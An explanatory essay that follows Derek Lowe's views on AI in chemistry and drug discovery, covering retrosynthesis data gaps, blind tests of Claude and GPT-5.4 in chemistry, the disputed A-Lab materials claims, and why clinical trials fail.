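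Some chemists who build these systems think that testing a model on its own misses the point. In *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research* (Smith, 2025), Gomes, of the Coscientist team, says people wrongly imagine researchers consulting a model like "an oracle". He and his student Robert MacKnight distinguish a passive model, which answers from its training, from an active one, which can search databases, run calculations and operate instruments. They worry about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, because a wrong procedure can lead someone to mix incompatible chemicals. Tools reduce the risk by letting the model check its answers.

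Glen Hocky and Andrew White similarly argue that a model doesn't need to be good at arithmetic when it can write a program to do it. In 2021 they predicted that language models would change chemistry, and a journal editor doubted that the subject would interest enough readers. When they graded their predictions in 2026, they counted tool use among the correct ones. They were also right that models would disrupt teaching and would write code with mistakes. They were only partly right that models would make chemists better programmers, since many people now paste in the code without thinking much about it. They were wrong to expect that cost would hold back adoption and that wording requests carefully would become a vital skill.

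Runcie and colleagues found some evidence that tools help. When they let another OpenAI model, o4-mini, write and run code, its score rose from 52% to 66%. For tasks such as counting atoms, it nearly always called standard chemistry software. Counting atoms requires no data, but a tool that plans syntheses relies on the published record of which reactions work, so it can only be as good as that record.

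### The failures nobody publishes

Lowe has become less confident about synthesis planning for this reason. In 2018 he judged that the software had won. He opened a later Chemistry World column, *Slow march of the retrosynthesis robots*, by admitting that he had been "rather optimistic" several years before and that his enthusiasm had cooled a bit. The reason given under the headline is biased and incomplete datasets. On The Chain he more bluntly called the literature of organic chemistry a "steaming, disorganized pile". He thought chemists might have to repeat much of it under controlled conditions before machines could learn from it properly, and said it pained him to say so.

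The main gap in the published data is failed reactions. Suppose a reaction works on 60 out of 100 molecules that contain a certain group, and chemists publish only the successes. A model trained on their papers will have data on only those 60, so it cannot learn that the reaction failed on 40% of the molecules. It also cannot distinguish a reaction that failed from one that nobody tried, since neither appears in the papers.

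In the essay *Robots Won't Solve Organic Synthesis* (2024), a former organic chemist describes giving a leading retrosynthesis program some difficult problems from his own work. It suggested all the logical routes, which he had already tried without success, and then "insane reactions". He adds that published successes can also mislead. One team could not reproduce a reported reaction because of the shape of the reaction tube.

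Chemists' habits also distort the data. Chemistry World reported on a study of amines, a family of nitrogen compounds, as ingredients for making crystals. It found that 17% of the known amine ingredients appeared in 79% of the reported structures. The less popular amines worked equally well when the researchers tried them, so their rarity reflected chemists' preferences. A model trained on such records would learn those preferences too.

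Adding more papers may not help much. *An exploration of dataset bias in single-step retrosynthesis prediction* found that every type of program tested was much less accurate on rare kinds of reaction than on common ones, and generalised poorly to kinds it had never seen. Two of the programs barely improved with more data unless it also contained more kinds of reaction. This supports Lowe's diagnosis and suggests that chemists could gain more from a varied set of new experiments than from repeating the whole literature.

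Software can get around part of the problem. Maziarz and colleagues described a retrosynthesis program called RetroChimera in *Nature* in 2026. Mahale (2026), in *This Week In Cheminformatics*, explains that it combines two models, one that edits the molecule as a network of atoms and bonds and another that generates its answer as SMILES. The second is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The program learns how much weight to give each model's suggestions, and the combination seems to do better on rarer reactions. The team also tested it on data from the drug companies GSK and Novartis, Lowe's employer.

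In blind tests, chemists found fewer hallucinated reactions in RetroChimera's suggestions. When a suggestion differed from the recorded reaction, they tended to prefer the suggestion. The judges were PhD-level organic chemists, according to Microsoft's product page, *RetroChimera*. The result is better than the tie that impressed Lowe in 2018, although it concerns single steps, not whole routes. It also means that a score based only on matching the published reaction would mark some good answers wrong. As in the 2017 comparison, though, the chemists judged the reactions only on paper. Molecule.one, which sells competing software, says that when it tested RetroChimera, a notable share of the reactions were still hallucinated.

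### Results the models could not have read

Gomes and MacKnight recommend testing models on information that appeared after their training, so that they cannot succeed by remembering. Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (2026) describes a test of this kind using NMR. Anthropic chemist David Kamber took 20 new compounds from preprints more recent than the models' training data, and used three Claude models and two standard programs to predict where each compound's signals would appear. Claude Opus 4.7 had the smallest average error for hydrogen, 0.079 parts per million, which is below the 0.20 that chemists would accept. For carbon it roughly tied with the better program, though both had average errors above the accepted limit of 1.0.

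Kamber then reversed the problem and gave Opus 4.7 the spectra and formulas of 15 compounds. It worked out all eight of the simpler structures on each of three attempts. For the seven harder ones he also supplied the starting material, and it solved each in at least two of three attempts. Without that hint it sometimes kept repeating the same reasoning and never reached an answer. The test was small and covered few types of molecule, but Opus 4.7 could not have copied these answers from a web page, as ChatGPT seems to have done with 4-chlorophenol in 2024.

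Planning a synthesis is closer to what Lowe has written about. *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026) used four molecules that university laboratories had made or were still trying to make, but had not published. One was a natural product, a lipid with a 68-atom ring and 22 stereocentres, positions where the three-dimensional arrangement has to be right. Segler's program could not handle natural products in 2017. Three Claude models, two of them unreleased, each tried once to plan a route to each molecule without access to the literature. All 12 attempts produced a complete route, in 26 to 84 minutes.

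The professors who supplied the molecules reviewed the routes without knowing which model had written each one. Noah Burns of Stanford and Timothy Newhouse of Yale compared the routes to the work of early graduate students. Sarah Reisman of Caltech thought the model could be a helpful tool for her group's syntheses. In the tests by Burns and Reisman, parts of several routes matched chemistry that their groups had used or investigated. Some of the steps the professors doubted were among those the models had listed as most likely to fail, which is encouraging given ChemBench's findings on confidence. The models were less impressive at strategy. In the Newhouse and Reisman tests they kept to well-established reactions, so they showed no sign of the surprising routes that Lowe predicted in 2018. Nobody ran the routes as written, and Anthropic was testing its own models.

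These results are hard to reconcile with Lowe's conservation of knowledge if he meant that a model can only return what somebody has already written, because Opus 4.7 found structures that were not in its training text. Lowe could fairly reply that the chemists who made the compounds already knew the structures, so nobody learned any new chemistry. Hocky and White reject the principle itself. They think that recombining knowledge with a language model, especially alongside human input and automated experiments, is not much different from how people produce it. White has a stake in this, since he heads science at a nonprofit that develops such tools and he owns shares in companies that automate research. Hocky and White are more cautious about synthesis, where they knew of no wide adoption of language models by early 2026.

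Lowe was talking about rearranging text, and a system that runs experiments can get around his argument because it also learns from the results. In late 2026, according to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, the two companies reported that they had "near-autonomously" invented and confirmed a new chemical process in 31 days.

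## Automated labs and the hard parts of drug discovery

An automated lab can discover something new about a reaction even if the drug it is helping to make will fail. Since 2024 Lowe has argued mainly about such failures. In BioCentury's *How Derek Lowe made a blog about drug development popular* (2024), he called himself "a short-term pessimist and a long-term optimist" about AI in drug development, nearly repeating a phrase he had used about drug-design software in 2019. He thought the industry's problems were "almost inversely proportional to the ability of AI to solve them". He said the really hard ones were picking targets and anticipating toxicity in humans, and he did not expect AI to solve either soon.

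### Why drugs fail

A drug can bind its target as intended and still do nothing for patients if the target doesn't matter much in the disease. On The Chain in September 2025, Lowe ranked a medicinal chemist's problems by difficulty. The everyday ones are which molecule to make next and how to make it. It is harder to know how potent and selective the molecule needs to be, and harder still to know whether the target is right for the disease. He ranked the question of whether to work on the disease at all above all of these. His example was Alzheimer's, where research is slow and very expensive and nobody knows the cause. He said AI would not help with the big questions.

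Lowe put the failure rate in clinical trials at about 85% and said that the target turns out to be wrong "80 something percent of the time". Both figures are informal estimates, and they are consistent only if wrong targets cause nearly all the failures, though he also blamed toxicity for some of them.

Toxicity is hard to foresee partly because the body changes the drug. In his column *Liver toxicity remains an unpredictable hurdle for medicinal chemists*, Lowe explains that a drug taken by mouth passes from the gut to the liver before it goes anywhere else, and the liver is full of enzymes that break down such compounds. Chemists therefore have to worry about the fragments as well as the drug.

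Lowe often attributes AI's weakness to a lack of data. He told The Chain about protein degraders, large molecules with two ends. One end grips the target and the other grips a protein that gets the cell to destroy the target. Small changes to the linker between the ends can have large effects that are extremely hard to predict. Lowe expected machine learning to help eventually, but said there was not yet enough solid data to train it.

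David Shaywitz argues more generally, in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), that AI does well when it has plenty of relevant observations, a clear objective, and fast, cheap and trustworthy feedback. Predicting protein structures suited AI unusually well because decades of experiments had supplied correct answers to learn from. In drug development, researchers often measure something convenient, such as an effect on cells in a dish, without knowing how well it predicts what will happen in a patient. This supports Lowe's "inversely proportional" rule, but it also suggests that the rule is not permanent, because better evidence about human disease would make the hard problems easier for AI too.

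### More candidates or better ones

Lowe's column *Robots queuing up to fail* opens with a prediction of a "continued barrage" of stories about AI advances. He does not want to dismiss them all, because some may prove to be real progress, but he asks readers to consider them in context. According to the line under the headline, claims of a revolution in drug discovery are "missing the biggest problem". Judging by the title, the problem is that faster discovery may only lengthen the queue of candidates waiting to fail in trials.

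The following numbers are invented to illustrate the point. Suppose that companies take 100 candidates into clinical trials and one in ten succeeds.

| | Candidates tried | Success rate | Drugs approved | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Twice as many candidates | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |
| Twice the success rate | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

Both improvements produce 20 drugs, but the first takes 200 trial programmes and the second takes 100. The number of programmes per approved drug is one divided by the success rate, so making more candidates does not change it. If companies can afford only 100 programmes, the extra candidates produce no extra drugs.

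In the same example, if the target is wrong for 80 of the 100 candidates, even flawless molecules would produce at most 20 drugs. That would be double the starting figure, so better molecules are well worth having even on Lowe's pessimistic estimate. But to get beyond 20, companies would have to choose better targets.

A team led by Andreas Bender, which included Shaywitz, compared the effects of equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate across the whole process. Raising clinical success gave the largest benefit, especially around Phase II, which is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. Much of the AI work is on far earlier stages, where data are plentiful. The venture capitalist Bruce Booth, who describes himself as a believer in AI for biology, has a similar view. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) reports Booth's worry that an abundance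 of AI-made candidates will worsen the industry's productivity problem, and compares Phase II to a slow toll booth that a faster car doesn't speed up.

The table is based on the assumption that the extra candidates are no better than the old ones, which may be too pessimistic. If cheap design lets companies test targets they would otherwise have ignored, even failed trials will teach them something about the disease.

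### The dispute with Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a joint winner of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry, was far more optimistic in April 2025. He told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that AI might end all diseases, possibly within a decade, according to Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025). The American Chemical Society's report *Generative AI in Science* names Lowe among the scientists who pushed back. It does not give his reasons, but his ranking of problems on The Chain five months later suggests one. Curing every disease would require finding the right target for each, and he thinks researchers usually choose the wrong target.

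Hassabis also founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company. He told Fortune (2026) that moving discovery from the lab into computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient". His main evidence was DeepMind's AlphaFold program, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. A structure helps chemists design a molecule that fits a protein, but it doesn't show whether blocking that protein will make a patient better. Even a huge gain in the efficiency of discovery would not shorten clinical trials. In February 2026 Isomorphic's cancer drugs were still in preclinical testing, and the company hoped to begin trials in people by the end of the year.

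Lowe does not accept the label of AI sceptic. "I like the stuff," he said on The Chain, adding that he only sounds negative beside the wildest hype. He told listeners not to assume that AI would do everything perfectly next week or that it was all garbage. He was more critical of the businesses, doubting that start-ups selling private versions of AlphaFold could offer anything the free versions did not, and he expected some bubbles to pop.

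### What Lowe expects machines to do

Lowe is much more hopeful about laboratory automation, and his argument for it is largely about how people should spend their time. In *What do you mean you had to lock the NMR*, a Chemistry World column probably from 2025, he recalls adjusting an NMR instrument by hand while watching a line on an oscilloscope. Experienced users distrusted automatic adjustment at first, then found that it gave equally good spectra. They had better reason to distrust an early sample changer in his old lab, which dropped whole rows of samples on the floor.

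Lowe suggests that chemists list everything they do, from the most routine to the most difficult. He thinks that searching the literature for conditions and setting up a series of reactions to test a hypothesis may well become routine. He advises chemists to get good at the difficult end, where people combine knowledge and experience to form the hypotheses, and to treat this as "a form of insurance". The title of another column, *Lab automation gives me more time at the top of the mountain*, expresses the hope that automation will leave more time for such work. Lowe wrote it when a new project required more bench work than usual, which he did not mind.

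On The Chain, Lowe recalled that after one of his talks someone asked about people who cannot work at the higher level. He replied that he had deliberately avoided the subject, because jobs that consist of making one compound after another are disappearing. Outsourcing had already eliminated many of them before automation did.

### The A-Lab and its new materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automated a good deal of this routine work, though for inorganic materials rather than drugs. Robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products by x-ray diffraction, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal. Software plans the recipes and interprets the results. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. (A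 target here is a material the lab is trying to make.)

Other chemists soon disputed the result. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the work as an example of the field's pitfalls. The editorial in Chemistry in Australia quotes an earlier version of their analysis, in which they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main chemical objection was about disorder. A prediction may give two metals in a crystal separate sets of positions, but in a real sample the metals may share positions at random. They thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered materials that the lab had mistaken for new, ordered ones. The chemist Susan Latturner told Chemistry World that until AI systems can handle this kind of mixing, a knowledgeable person must work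 out what the lab has made.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with further data. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he conceded that a person could fit the diffraction patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous lab could achieve. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but a poor one of the claim to have found 41 new compounds, because that claim depended on the quality of the fitting.

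The team later published a correction in Nature and removed the word "novel" from the paper's title. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also report re-analysing the diffraction patterns by hand, which confirmed the platform's conclusion that it had made the intended material in 36 of the 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four.

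The A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (July 2026). When a rack jams at night, the lab alerts a graduate student, who can try to fix it from bed.

### GPT-5.4 and the Chan–Lam reaction

OpenAI and Molecule.one worked on a problem much closer to Lowe's job. The Chan–Lam coupling uses copper to join a nitrogen atom to a carbon atom, a bond found in many medicines. The reaction gives poor yields with primary sulfonamides, compounds in which the nitrogen is bonded to a sulfur atom and two hydrogens. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how the companies connected the language model GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry agent and automated lab, and found an additive that improved the reaction.

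Molecule.one's chemists wrote prompts asking whether a general strategy might improve a class of reactions. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals. The chemists read the highest-ranked ones, steered the model's next attempt and chose four proposals to test. The best proposal was to try mild oxidants such as TEMPO, a stable molecule with an unpaired electron. Maria turned the proposal into detailed instructions, ran the reactions and analysed the data, and GPT-5.4 used the results to propose a second round. People made small corrections, the largest being to rule out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the stronger oxidants. They also prepared reagents, repeated key reactions by hand and wrote the paper.

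Maria ran 10,080 reactions in the two rounds, which would take a chemist doing three every working day about 13 years. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. When chemists repeated 14 pairs of starting materials at ordinary laboratory scale, TEMPO raised the yield for 11 and more than doubled it for eight. An average of 25% is still low, but a medicinal chemist often needs only enough of a compound to test it. The second round also showed that a much cheaper compound related to TEMPO worked nearly as well.

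It is less clear how far GPT-5.4 predicted the result. OpenAI writes that the model suggested TEMPO could improve the reaction. But Stanisław Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the system was initially doubtful. On his account, it had a good reason to include TEMPO, mainly as a probe to learn how the reaction works, but would probably have dropped the idea if fewer experiments had been available. He calls the outcome "engineered serendipity". He also found some of the model's chemical reasoning unclear or simplistic.

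Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint and supported its claim to novelty. OpenAI listed replication by independent laboratories among the next steps. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, told Buntz (2026, *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*) that the protocols were public but there was no plan to release the raw data from the automated reactions. That is a pity, because those data must include thousands of the poor yields that chemists seldom publish.

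No comment by Lowe on the A-Lab or the Chan–Lam work has been found. The Chan–Lam project belongs with "how do I make it", at the everyday end of his ranking of problems. It does raise some doubt about his advice about insurance, though. Lowe expected machines to take over setting up reactions and thought people were best at forming hypotheses, but in this project GPT-5.4 supplied the hypothesis and people chose among its suggestions.

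### Coley's gap and the optimists' case

Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, places the main obstacle earlier in drug discovery than Lowe does. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026) argues that AI has made it easy to propose molecules but that making and testing them remains slow, a difference he calls the "execution gap". As a graduate student he helped build the MIT robot that Lowe covered in 2019, and he writes that it worked only within narrow limits. Powders stick, some liquids are too thick to pump, and AI-written recipes still leave out details that a robot needs. He compares today's best automated labs to "fenced-in explorers" because they can test only the hypotheses their equipment can handle. He also cites the A-Lab dispute as evidence that interpreting a result can be as hard as obtaining it.

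Coley and Lowe agree that there are plenty of ideas for molecules. They differ mostly because Coley is writing about chemistry as a whole, including catalysts and battery materials, and explicitly sets clinical trials aside. Closing the execution gap might be most of the work of developing a new catalyst, but for a drug it would get a company to the start of trials sooner without answering Lowe's questions about the target.

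Optimists reply that enough cheap experiments will change the questions researchers can ask. Jastrzębski argues that scientists have had to be cautious because experiments were expensive, and that they may soon test hundreds of plausible ideas in parallel. Ceder told Scientific American that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest, while quick answers lead them to ask different questions. Bahl, Lowe's host on The Chain, could imagine language models giving expert-level scientific advice within five to ten years. Lowe could too, but he had seen no progress towards it.

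Some companies already use automation to study the biology. Recursion, in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, photographing cells after different treatments and using AI to search the images for unexpected drug targets. It has taken several candidates into clinical trials. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, told Scientific American that the industry could either run far more experiments at the same failure rate or build better models of disease. His institute is trying to build better models. Roche said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster, which is useful but concerns speed rather than the chance of success.

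Recursion's approach is the more direct challenge to Lowe, because better targets should mean fewer failures in Phase II. It will take a long time to find out whether its targets are better. Suppose a company took 20 candidates through trials and four succeeded, twice the rate in the example above. Even if its targets were no better than before, it would do at least that well about 13% of the time by luck.
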